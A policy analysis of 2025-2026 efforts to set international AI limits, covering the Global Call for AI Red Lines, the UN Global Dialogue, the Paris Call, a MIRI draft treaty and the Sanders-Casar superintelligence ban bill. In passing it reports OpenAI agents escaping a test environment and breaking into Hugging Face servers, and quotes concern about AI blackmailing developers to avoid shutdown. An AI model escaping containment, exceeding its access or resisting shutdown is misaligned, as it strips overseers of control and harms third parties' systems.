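Vague terms were not to blame for the November result, however. Everybody understood "negotiate", "protocol" and "prohibitions", and Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions" because their meaning was clear. Better definitions would not have changed its delegation's instructions.

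Clearer wording could still make a future rule easier to apply. Negotiators could turn the measures in the December 2025 draft into duties instead of adding another adjective to "human control". For example, the rule could require a state to set the area, duration and maximum number of attacks before activating a weapon, to keep a record of those limits, and to keep a working way to stop the weapon. Armies could choose different limits for a ship at sea and a drone over a town, which would preserve the flexibility that the European states wanted. An investigator could examine the record if the state agreed to hand it over.

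## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and the reply at the United Nations

A civil society campaign for limits on AI as a whole launched on 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Weapons experts in Geneva were debating only a single class of system. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and ensure they are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

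More than 200 people initially signed the call, including 10 Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). More than 300 people and 90 organisations have now signed. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao had also signed the earlier Beijing red lines. Other signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW. Most of the politicians who signed are former leaders, former ministers or members of parliaments, so their signatures do not commit any government.

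The campaign's call is for a finished agreement with enforcement by the end of 2026, but the suggestions on its website for that date are much milder. Either the General Assembly would pass a resolution "noting and welcoming" a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or willing ministers would issue a joint statement launching talks on a binding treaty. The milder version is the fairer test, because the Council of Europe's negotiators took almost two years to write their AI treaty and the campaign gave the whole world fifteen months.

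### A call with no lines in it

The call sets a deadline for governments to act but does not specify what AI must not do. The campaign's website lists ten examples of possible red lines, with a note that it "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines". Scientists and diplomats are supposed to define them together.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and was one of the call's two lead organisers, defended this choice in an online discussion soon after the launch. He thought putting a specific line in the statement would probably have ended the project. He argued that exact wording is difficult and should come out of a negotiation. Even the core team couldn't agree on wording for the different lines, and he believed some versions would have done more harm than good.

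One critic replied that the statement, without any lines, amounted to a request that governments agree to govern AI well by the end of 2026, which nobody opposes. The examples didn't help much, because few of them made clear when somebody would have to act. To show that the format wouldn't keep out bad rules, the critic wrote three more examples in the same style, including a ban on AI systems that threaten a substantial share of jobs and one on systems that take water from communities short of it. The critic also expected trouble when signatories discovered that they had endorsed different things.

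Segerie answered that the call was narrower than that. It asks for an international agreement rather than a local law, and for outright prohibitions rather than a duty to run tests. It names dangers such as engineered pandemics and loss of human control, and proposes to build on the thresholds companies have already published. He conceded that many of the lines would have a grey area but thought an arbitrary limit was better than none. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants work with a maximum yearly chance of catastrophe, such as one in 10,000, and having a number matters more than getting it exactly right. A treaty could leave such details to a technical body that updates them.

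The comparison with nuclear plants is weaker than it looks, because engineers can estimate a reactor's chance of failure from long records of how pumps and valves perform. No such records exist for a model nobody has built before. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for Segerie's idea of a technical body, because its members can update its lists of chemicals. But the convention's main text already defines chemical weapons and bans them. The Global Call postpones both the ban and its details, so diplomats have no wording to send their governments for approval.

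Some of the website's examples would give a drafter more to work with than others. One would prohibit systems that deceive people into believing they are talking to a human. The user can notice the breach, and the developer knows how to avoid it. Three others have problems that appear once somebody tries to apply them:

- **Persuasion.** The ban covers systems whose persuasive ability "demonstrably" exceeds that of human experts and that people use to manipulate large populations. A million automated accounts that argue only as well as a good campaigner would be legal.
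- **Cyberattacks.** The ban covers systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. A model could cross this line without changing at all, if the defenders became slower.
- **Termination.** The ban covers systems that nobody can immediately shut down once people lose control of them. A developer can't shut down a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a strict reader would conclude that the rule bans every capable model with public weights.

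The campaign's list had eight examples when the critic read it. The organisers have since added persuasion and children's safety and written out what the cyber example covers. The longer versions are easier to argue with, which makes them more useful to negotiators.

### Six domains from six workshops

After the launch, the organisers held six workshops within six months, two in Paris and one each in New York, London, Singapore and Delhi. According to the campaign, the attendees included officials from the EU, Britain, Brazil, India and Japan, as well as researchers from frontier developers. The same six risks came up each time: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety.

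The campaign says the six areas "surfaced independently" and presents them as a sign of convergence. Their independence is doubtful because the same organisers convened the meetings, and the call that brought people there already mentioned engineered pandemics, the manipulation of children and the loss of human control. The agreement is also only on subjects, so governments could still want different rules. Two governments could both list offensive cyber capabilities while one wants to ban the release of hacking tools and the other wants only to know who is building them. The experts at the London workshop had already struggled to agree on definitions.

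A list of subjects still has some value to diplomats, who need an agenda before they can draft a text. It also shows negotiators which subjects, such as weapons of mass destruction and offensive cyber capabilities, have little national law to build on.

### What Guterres called a red line

The campaign hoped that governments would define red lines at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and summarise them in an outcome document. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the meeting with four priorities. IISD, a sustainable development think tank, reported them as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) listed the second as human rights instead of red lines.

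Both reports are accurate, though IISD's uses Guterres's label for his second priority and Xinhua's describes its content. *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of the opening session, shows that he introduced this priority with the words "Red lines. Human rights are not negotiable." He then said that AI must never strip away dignity or entrench discrimination, and that in courts, hospitals and policing "machines can inform, but humans must decide and answer".

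The head of the UN was now using the phrase, but with a different meaning. Guterres's red lines cover discrimination and official decisions about people, but not weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or systems that escape control. The campaign had left the content open, so he could supply his own, and he chose a subject on which the UN has a large body of agreed language.

Guterres proposed the firmest limits in his speech under other headings. Under safety, he proposed a pledge to protect children. Under it, "no company should deploy" a system that children can access unless it has undergone child-specific testing and has independent oversight, and no company should allow its AI to generate sexual images of children. Both rules specify who must comply and what is prohibited. He also called for international law to ban weapons that select and kill people without human control. Guterres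 therefore asked for absolute limits in two of the six areas on the campaign's list, children's safety and autonomous weapons, without calling either limit a red line.

In the same speech he asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to verify risks. A baseline is a minimum that every developer has to reach, such as a standard set of tests. He used the term alongside "red lines" to mean something different, so it was not a later, softer replacement.

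### Adapters instead of limits

Officials who ran the next morning's safety session preferred a third word, "interoperability". In *Thematic discussion 3*, the UN transcript of the session, the facilitator compares AI rules to electrical systems. Countries have different plugs and voltages, and travellers manage with adapters. She said that making all the rules the same is "neither realistic nor entirely necessary". Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, proposed "minimal viable interoperability" before the next Dialogue, with shared terms, comparable classes of risk and compatible incident reports.

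Even this modest aim is hard to reach. Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys described trying to use an AI model to match one set of rules to another. "Transparency" in an international technical standard meant that a developer could explain its model, while in the EU's AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence. The two requirements had similar intentions, but their controls did not match.

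The electrical comparison also explains why red lines fitted poorly into the session. An adapter is useful because countries keep their own rules, whereas a red line works only if they all have the same one, since a developer could otherwise move to a country that permits the dangerous model. Interoperability would help later with enforcement, because an inspector in one country could rely on tests done in another, but governments would still have to decide what to forbid.

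The Dialogue was not designed to settle such a question. Its Estonian co-chair told delegates that the objective was "not to eliminate differences, but to better understand them". *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, published by the UN's technology office (ODET), lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. Red lines are not among them. But participants at a meeting of governments, companies and campaigners in Geneva that week "pressed for agreed-upon red lines", according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*.

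The European Union told the meeting that its laws intervene "only" where risk is "too high or unacceptable" (*Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). "Unacceptable" is the EU's usual word for the practices banned by Article 5 of its AI Act, so the EU was alluding to the largest set of binding AI prohibitions in the world. But it did not call them red lines, list any of them or suggest that other countries adopt them. It offered to share its experience and asked for a commitment that technology should serve everyone.

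*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars' comparison of the statements, found that the text from the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, never mentioned human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither did the statements by Japan and Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human rights explicitly. The subject that recurred across the statements was access to AI technology.

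Guterres had applied the term "red lines" to human rights, the subject that most visibly divided the delegations. Rules against helping terrorists make nerve agents would divide them less, since nearly every state has already accepted the treaties on such weapons. There is no sign that any delegation objected to the term because of its link to human rights, and the countries most interested in access would probably have put it first whatever Guterres said.

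### September: one call for red lines and one for thresholds

Frontier AI became a much more urgent subject over the summer, after OpenAI confirmed in July that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later said that its agents had run code on dozens of servers and gained full access to one, according to Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026).

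On 7 September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council that "countries hosting AI and those involved in its supply chains" should "come together around agreed red lines". Those countries are a smaller and more useful group than all 193 UN members. A handful of countries host the frontier developers, and a few more make the chips and the machines that produce them. If they agreed on a limit, a developer would have few places to move to avoid it.

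Türk also came closer than Guterres to describing a limit on frontier models. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI is "too powerful" if it "escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers" to avoid being turned off. An investigator can document escape and blackmail, but they are less useful as measures of power, because a mediocre model can get out of a badly built test environment and an extremely capable one may stay inside. A drafter would do better to treat them as triggers for an investigation or a halt.

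A week later Türk published an open letter to states and companies. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026), a reprint of a UN News report, describes requests that a legislature could act on more easily: companies should have to report serious incidents, someone should verify what their models can do, and no company should "decide by itself which risks the world must accept". According to Brakel (2026), in the Future of Life Institute statement *We must pressure AI companies*, Türk also urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI.

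National leaders used a different term in a joint appeal that 22 of them published on 21 September, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first signatories came from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, along with the president of the European Commission. Neither the United States nor China was among them. The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

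The last phrase goes further than what ministers agreed to in Seoul in 2024, and it is the closest any large group of governments came in 2026 to what the campaign wanted, but it still falls far short. Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, but the text does not require the developer to stop in the meantime or define what level of ability counts. "Explore creating" also does not commit anyone to create anything.

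The Global Call also uses the leaders' word "thresholds", asking governments to hold developers "accountable to shared thresholds" in the sentence before its deadline. A government could therefore adopt part of the campaign's text and leave out the part about red lines.

Bogantes Zamora, who had led the July session on adapters with Finlay, moved in the same direction. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, published that day, she and Finlay (2026) still wanted a common baseline built from existing texts such as the Seoul commitments. But they now added that developers should release new systems only after independent tests "against agreed thresholds of what they can do".

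Guterres addressed the General Assembly the next day. He asked the countries leading in AI to share information on new safety risks and proposed a multilateral framework for managing them, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) quotes him asking for the "responsible pacing of AI". He used absolute language only for weapons, saying that life-and-death decisions "must never be surrendered to machines".

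The terms in circulation that month are easy to confuse, and they would have very different consequences. Suppose a developer has trained a model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus:

| Term | Who used it in 2026 | What it would mean for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | Guterres in July, Türk | Nobody may release it, or perhaps even build it |
| Capability threshold | The leaders' call | States meet to discuss it |
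| Agreed threshold | Bogantes Zamora and Finlay | It needs independent testing before release |
| Common baseline | Guterres in July | Its developer must meet the same minimum standards as others |
| Risk management | Guterres in September | Somebody must reduce the danger to an acceptable level |
| Interoperability | Officials in Geneva | One country can use another's test results |

Risk management is the most flexible of these. It could be as strict as a red line if the acceptable level of risk were zero, but it could require very little if developers set that level themselves, as they do under the EU's Code of Practice.

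### "A globalist scheme"

President Donald Trump spoke less than an hour after Guterres. He said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution. He said the Department of Justice would monitor AI instead. He also announced "super intelligence" as the technology's new official name, but the leaders who spoke after him did not use it.

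Trump compared people who warn about AI to people who warn about climate change. He did not distinguish between red lines, thresholds and frameworks, and probably no other term would have made international control acceptable to him. The industry could not change his mind either. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were on their way to the UN to ask for the kind of oversight he was rejecting.

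The campaign had been more hopeful about Washington. Its website lists Vice President JD Vance among leaders who have "voiced support for binding international guardrails", but his government took the opposite position in September. Campaigning for a general term carries this risk, because a politician can speak favorably of guardrails without committing to a treaty, and a campaign can count the remark as support for one.

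### The organisers choose a line

Two days after Trump's speech, the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asked governments to "limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until it can be done safely". It was issued by CeSIA and The Future Society, which manage the Global Call, and AI Safety Connect, which brings governments and AI researchers together. A year earlier, the campaign's website had mentioned self-improvement only in one example, alongside self-replication.

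The statement explains the choice by arguing that institutions need time to deal with every other danger, and that self-improving AI would take that time away. Companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits", so governments should build on those limits to establish "a common, independently verified threshold". An authority would make developers prove that their most capable systems are safe, including systems they use only internally. Covering internal systems matters because a company can use a model to design its successor without releasing it.

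This gives a government much more to adopt than the original call did, because it covers one activity and names an authority. A ministry could start drafting from it. But the wording is softer than "red line" suggests. "Limit" could mean a ban, a speed limit or a licence. "Until it can be done safely" makes the prohibition temporary and leaves open who decides when it ends. The statement does not refer to self-improvement as a red line. It asks for "negotiations on international thresholds", taking the word "thresholds" from the leaders, and urges more governments to join the leaders' call.

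Basing the threshold on the companies' own thresholds would be harder than the statement implies, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's differ so much. Less than seven weeks after the statement appeared, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. If governments had adopted Anthropic's threshold, they would already have to decide what happens to a company that has crossed it, whereas under OpenAI's they might have years, or at least months, before they had to decide.

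The statement is also a rough test of Segerie's claim that the original call would have failed if it had named a red line. By 28 September, four days after publication, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed the statement. The Global Call started with more than 200 prominent signatories. The new list has no Nobel laureates or former presidents.

This fits his prediction, but it is weak evidence. The organisers wrote the statement during a busy week to respond to the leaders' call, and they may not have spent months collecting famous names, as campaigns do before a launch. Some supporters may also have thought one signature was enough. The smaller list is not necessarily a worse result, because a foreign ministry gains little from knowing that 300 people favour limits in general, and somewhat more from knowing which limit 22 expert organisations would put first.

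### The deadline

The most recent text from governments is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. AI Safety Connect and Bengio's organisation LawZero also signed.

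The signatories agreed to set up "a structured framework for cooperation". They first commit to a common way of evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, which are three of the campaign's six areas. They will publish the results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings. They also promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". What this requires of a company depends on the country, and it requires nothing where the authorities have not set or recognised a standard for frontier models.

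The official copies of the Paris Call differ slightly. The signatories describe the need for quick results as an area of consensus. The version on the French president's website, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but the Canadian version leaves out "verification". The omission may be a mistake, or one office may have posted an earlier draft. But verification was one of the campaign's main demands, and a government that disliked it could cite the Canadian text.

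Set against the steps that the campaign had suggested, the year looks like this:

| What the campaign suggested | What happened |
|---|---|
| A group of pioneering countries advances the idea of red lines | More than 27 leaders had signed the call for control by 24 September, with "capability thresholds" instead |
| The UN's scientific panel publishes a brief on clear and verifiable red lines | The panel published a brief on AI agents and the risk of losing human control |
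| States endorse initial red lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026 | The campaign held a workshop in Delhi during the summit but reports no endorsement by states |
| The Geneva Dialogue summarises agreed red lines | The co-chairs' four points of convergence do not include them |
| By the end of 2026, a resolution welcomes red lines, or ministers launch treaty talks | Six governments agreed in Paris to cooperate on evaluation and risk management |

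Neither the leaders' call nor the Paris Call meets even the milder form of the deadline. The leaders' call asks states to explore an institution, the Paris Call sets up cooperation among six governments, and neither launches treaty negotiations. The General Assembly could in principle still pass a resolution before the year ends, but it would have no list of red lines to welcome. The Global Dialogue does not meet again until May 2027.

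The campaign can fairly claim some progress on the first two of its five steps. On the scale of uptake used for other texts, "red lines" appeared in officials' speeches in 2026, while thresholds and evaluation appeared in official texts. It is uncertain how much of this is due to the campaign. The leaders' call opens with AI systems that had evaded safeguards and broken into real computers, and the chief executives of the largest developers had asked for a slower pace that same month. Governments would probably have responded to those events even if nobody had published a call for red lines.

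### Would other words have helped?

Wording can't explain the American position, because the mildest text got the same answer as the strictest. The leaders' call avoided the term "red lines", banned nothing and asked only for an institution to be explored, but Trump still rejected international control the following day. Any agreement without the United States would leave out most of the leading frontier developers. China had not signed either text, so a change in the American position would not have been enough.

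Development priorities explain much of what happened in Geneva. Bogantes Zamora told the safety session that US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. She added that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI rules. A ban on certain frontier models would restrict something many of these governments do not have. They wanted computing power, training and a say in the rules, and a call for red lines offered them none of these.

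But a drafter can address that. The leaders' call promises to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and to give all regions access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed it. The promise may not be why they signed, but environmental treaties that offered help to developing countries attracted far more members than those that didn't. The Global Call's short text contains no similar promise.

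Any effect of wording is easiest to see among the governments that were willing to sign something. Trump's opposition did not stop Norway, Canada or Finland from endorsing two texts in seven weeks. They could have written that developers must not release a model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon, but they wrote about thresholds and evaluation instead. Perhaps they hoped that the United States or China would join later, or did not want to restrict companies whose products they use. They may also have found "threshold" easier to agree on because it let each government put off deciding what happens when a model crosses one.

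The campaign did not specify what the red lines should be, which made that postponement easier. When these leaders looked for language in September, they could find common safety tests in the Seoul commitments and thresholds in company policies, but no wording that 300 eminent people had already asked them to adopt. Segerie may be right that those people would never have agreed on any. If so, the diplomats faced in 2026 the same difficulty that the organisers had avoided in 2025, with less time and more to lose by getting the wording wrong.

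## Complete legal texts written by advocates and legislators

Diplomats looking for wording in September 2026 could have used a complete treaty text published in November 2025 by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". On 23 September 2026, the day after Trump rejected international control of AI at the UN, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill with a similar aim, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

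Both texts specify who must comply and what they must not do, which most red lines leave out. But the texts differ in how they define what is forbidden, and this affects what happens to existing AI systems.

### A treaty that counts computing power

The MIRI draft would postpone the development of superintelligence until somebody can build it safely, which could take decades. It would require each state to prevent such work within its borders. National law would bind companies, as it does under the Biological Weapons Convention.

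A state could not enforce a ban that relied only on a description of superintelligence, because nobody can show that a system is smarter than people at everything until somebody has built it. The draft therefore restricts what a developer would need to build such a system. It measures training in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
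| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | No restriction |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100s together (about $500,000 worth in 2025) | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify | Prohibited |

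The draft's upper limit on computing power for training is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and they chose a low limit because they think one set too high would do enormous harm. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as much computing power as the draft would allow, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much.

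People could still use both models, because the draft forbids new training runs but allows existing AI. A training run is also easier to judge than an ability, because an inspector can compare the declared total of computation with the number of chips and the hours they ran.

The limit on chips supports the ban on large training runs much better than it supports the approval rule. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations but only two weeks to reach 10^22. A group with $500,000 could therefore use unmonitored chips to carry out a training run that requires approval.

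Any fixed limit also weakens as researchers find better methods. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration of normal progress, a run at the limit two years from now would match a run nine times as large today. Finke notes that, for this reason, even a limit below the level developers commonly use would not pause AI development.

The ban on research is meant to close this gap, and it is the hardest part of the draft to apply. Scher and colleagues call the restrictions narrow but say they may eventually have to expand. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but would have to learn about a new training method from interviews or whistleblowers. The same method might also make a medical model cheaper, and someone would have to decide whether the treaty forbade the method.

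### What the draft shares with arms control

Many of the draft's mechanisms resemble those in existing arms control agreements. It relies on challenge inspections and has an executive council, both of which the Chemical Weapons Convention also provides for. It also supports separate efforts by the United States and China to check compliance for themselves, much as the United States and the Soviet Union used their own satellites to monitor each other's missiles.

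The draft gives a few governments far more power than the chemical weapons treaty does. The OPCW's council has 41 members, and seats rotate. The AI council would begin with two, the United States and China, and might later add other states with leverage over AI. Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty can adapt faster when fewer parties have to agree to a change. The council could change the computing limits after the treaty took effect. A government outside the council would be accepting limits that two rivals could later rewrite, which may be harder to defend at home than the limits themselves.

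The AI draft is also harsher on countries that stay out. The Biological Weapons Convention leaves suspected breaches to the Security Council, whereas the AI draft provides for sanctions and visa bans, and its summary of enforcement includes disrupting the development of superintelligence "if needed". It goes further because one holdout could defeat the whole scheme. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. But a treaty does not bind a state that has not joined it, so foreign ministries would want to know what "disrupt" allows before they signed.

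The paper lists other drawbacks of the agreement. It would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian control, but the paper treats racing ahead as the worse option.

### How a treaty like this would end

A treaty that lasts until superintelligence is safe needs a way to determine when it is safe. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". The MIRI researchers propose requiring an established consensus that methods of aligning superintelligence (making it pursue the goals people intend) work. Under either proposal, someone would still have to decide when a consensus existed.

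Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the cap on computing power, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. In practice, relaxation can have the same effect as termination, because a high enough cap restricts nobody. Finke judges possible conditions by four tests. The most important is accuracy, meaning how well the condition reflects the real level of danger. The other three are how much sovereignty it leaves to states, how easily they can verify it, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

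| Way out | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None written into the treaty | Parties cannot disagree about whether a condition has been met | The limits may outlast the danger |
| A fixed term, then a vote on extending it | Easy to verify and well tested | Developers can prepare to race on the day it expires |
| Withdrawal by one state after extraordinary events | Protects sovereignty | Others may dispute the withdrawal, as happened when North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty |
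| Approval by a council of experts | Could follow the real risk | States may weigh the risks differently |

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party generally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies it. The parties can end the treaty at any time if they all agree. A single state might also try to justify leaving by arguing that circumstances had changed fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw, and Finke suggests that this could happen if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the parties. Dropping the exit clause to avoid an argument therefore makes the treaty stricter, and some governments will refuse to sign it.

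The question governments ask an expert council matters as much as who sits on it. They could ask it to estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the treaty. Or they could give it a list of technical problems and relax the limits once researchers had solved them. The list would be easier to verify, but researchers might solve every problem and still not know how to control a superintelligent system. Finke also expects companies to work hard to satisfy any condition, whatever its purpose, because they have so much money at stake.

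Finke recommends combining several of these options. The treaty would run for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is shorter than the notice period in about 70% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study.

This would let governments sign before agreeing on what "safe" means, which is probably the only way they could sign soon. It would also postpone the hardest negotiation until companies were waiting for the limits to end.

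### A bill that binds everybody

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office. An American negotiator with that instruction might well start from something like the MIRI draft.

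The bill binds every "person" in the United States, which in American law normally includes companies. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it covers anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys a forbidden system, whether they deploy it inside a company or sell it to the public. Covering internal use closes a gap in laws such as the EU's, which mostly apply once a product reaches the market. The word "possess" extends the ban much further, since read literally it could cover a student who has downloaded a forbidden model. "Fund" could cover the developer's investors.

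*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary released by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, on 3 September, defined superintelligence to include any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the version introduced on 23 September requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A model that only equalled people at law, medicine and programming might have met the first definition but would not meet the second. Whether a system meets the second definition also depends on which people it has to beat, since a model can outperform the average adult at most written tasks long before it outperforms the best specialists.

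The other definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No laboratory can test for this ability directly, so a prosecutor would have to infer it from smaller tests, and defence experts would presumably draw a different conclusion from the same results.

The pause is much easier to apply. It would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the figure the EU also uses. It would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

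By Finke's tests, this exit condition is fairly easy to verify but not very accurate, because it measures the state of a government department rather than the danger from AI. A Congress that disliked AI could prolong the pause by refusing to pay for the department's staff. A well-funded department could open years before anyone knew how to control the systems it was licensing.

### Do the "precursor" traits cover existing systems?

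The bill's most contested clause applies before anyone reaches superintelligence. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Stan adds that the sponsors' section-by-section summary names a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign.

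Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw the AI that frontier developers already have. Its best evidence is the sponsors' September statement that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers.

A defender could answer that the first trait refers to automating the whole research process, while today's models still work under human direction. That reading is reasonable, and American courts often resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. But a developer facing up to 20 years in prison would be unwise to rely on it, especially when the law's sponsors had used "automate" more loosely. The penalties also cover reckless violations, so a developer who knew of a serious risk that its model had the trait, and carried on, could be guilty without intending to break the law.

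The word "greatly" is no clearer. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its research. To decide what "greatly" means, a jury could sensibly use Anthropic's own threshold, which doubling the pace of progress is enough to cross, or OpenAI's, which requires roughly a fivefold increase.

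Reason's criticism is harder to answer on hacking, because existing AI has already done it. When the sponsors announced the bill, they referred to the attack on Hugging Face by more than a thousand escaped OpenAI agents, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Reason is therefore right that the list covers at least some current systems.

Sanders and Casar do not appear to have replied to Reason. Their case for the bill suggests they would not regard its coverage as a mistake. They say current models are already dangerous, and Sanders compared the industry to a driver speeding towards a cliff, who should "hit the brakes" instead of easing off the accelerator. The MIRI draft also deliberately sets its limit below what developers have already done.

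A more serious problem is that two parts of the bill don't fit together. The charter system assumes that some advanced AI will be legal once the department has written its rules. If the most capable current models already have a precursor trait, the department would have few advanced systems left to charter. The sponsors could say that the trait list should exclude chartered systems or that developers must remove these abilities first, but the two options would create very different laws.

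Drafters can avoid this problem in several ways. They can forbid new training after a certain date, as the MIRI draft in effect does, and leave existing models in use. They can attach a test and a score to each trait, so that developers can check whether they have crossed the line. If they want to remove existing systems, they can state what owners must do with them and by when, as the Biological Weapons Convention did for existing stocks. The wording "could lead to" does none of this. Better memory and planning could lead to superintelligence, but they also make an AI system more useful for ordinary work such as accounting.

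### Casar's "skinny bill"

In early November 2026, a day after METR published its estimate, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on social media. RSI is recursive self-improvement, the subject of the civil society statement in September. In a podcast interview released on 11 November, Casar said a "skinny bill" against RSI would be an important priority for the new Congress and might attract some Republicans. Unlike the ban on superintelligence, it would be temporary, applying only until people had better control of the situation.

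Dropping the new department and the permanent ban would give opponents two fewer major provisions to attack, but the remaining sentence would still be hard to write. When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. Its first precursor trait comes closest to a definition, so a skinny bill that copied it would face the same argument over the words "automate" and "greatly".

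Most software engineers at AI companies now use AI to write code, and some of that code is used to train the next model. A ban on all such work would stop the industry, while a ban on only research with no human involvement would permit almost everything companies do today. Congress would have to set a limit somewhere between the two and decide what records companies must keep to show whether they are within it.

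### Does it help to write everything down?

Reactions to the American bill began before outsiders had seen the full text. On 3 September the think tank ITIF (2026) called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". Marcus (2026) also opposed the bill that day in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, although he is a prominent critic of the industry and had asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023. He accepted the global pause that Sanders called for in a social media post, but thought the bill went too far because its ban would be permanent and the United States would impose it alone.

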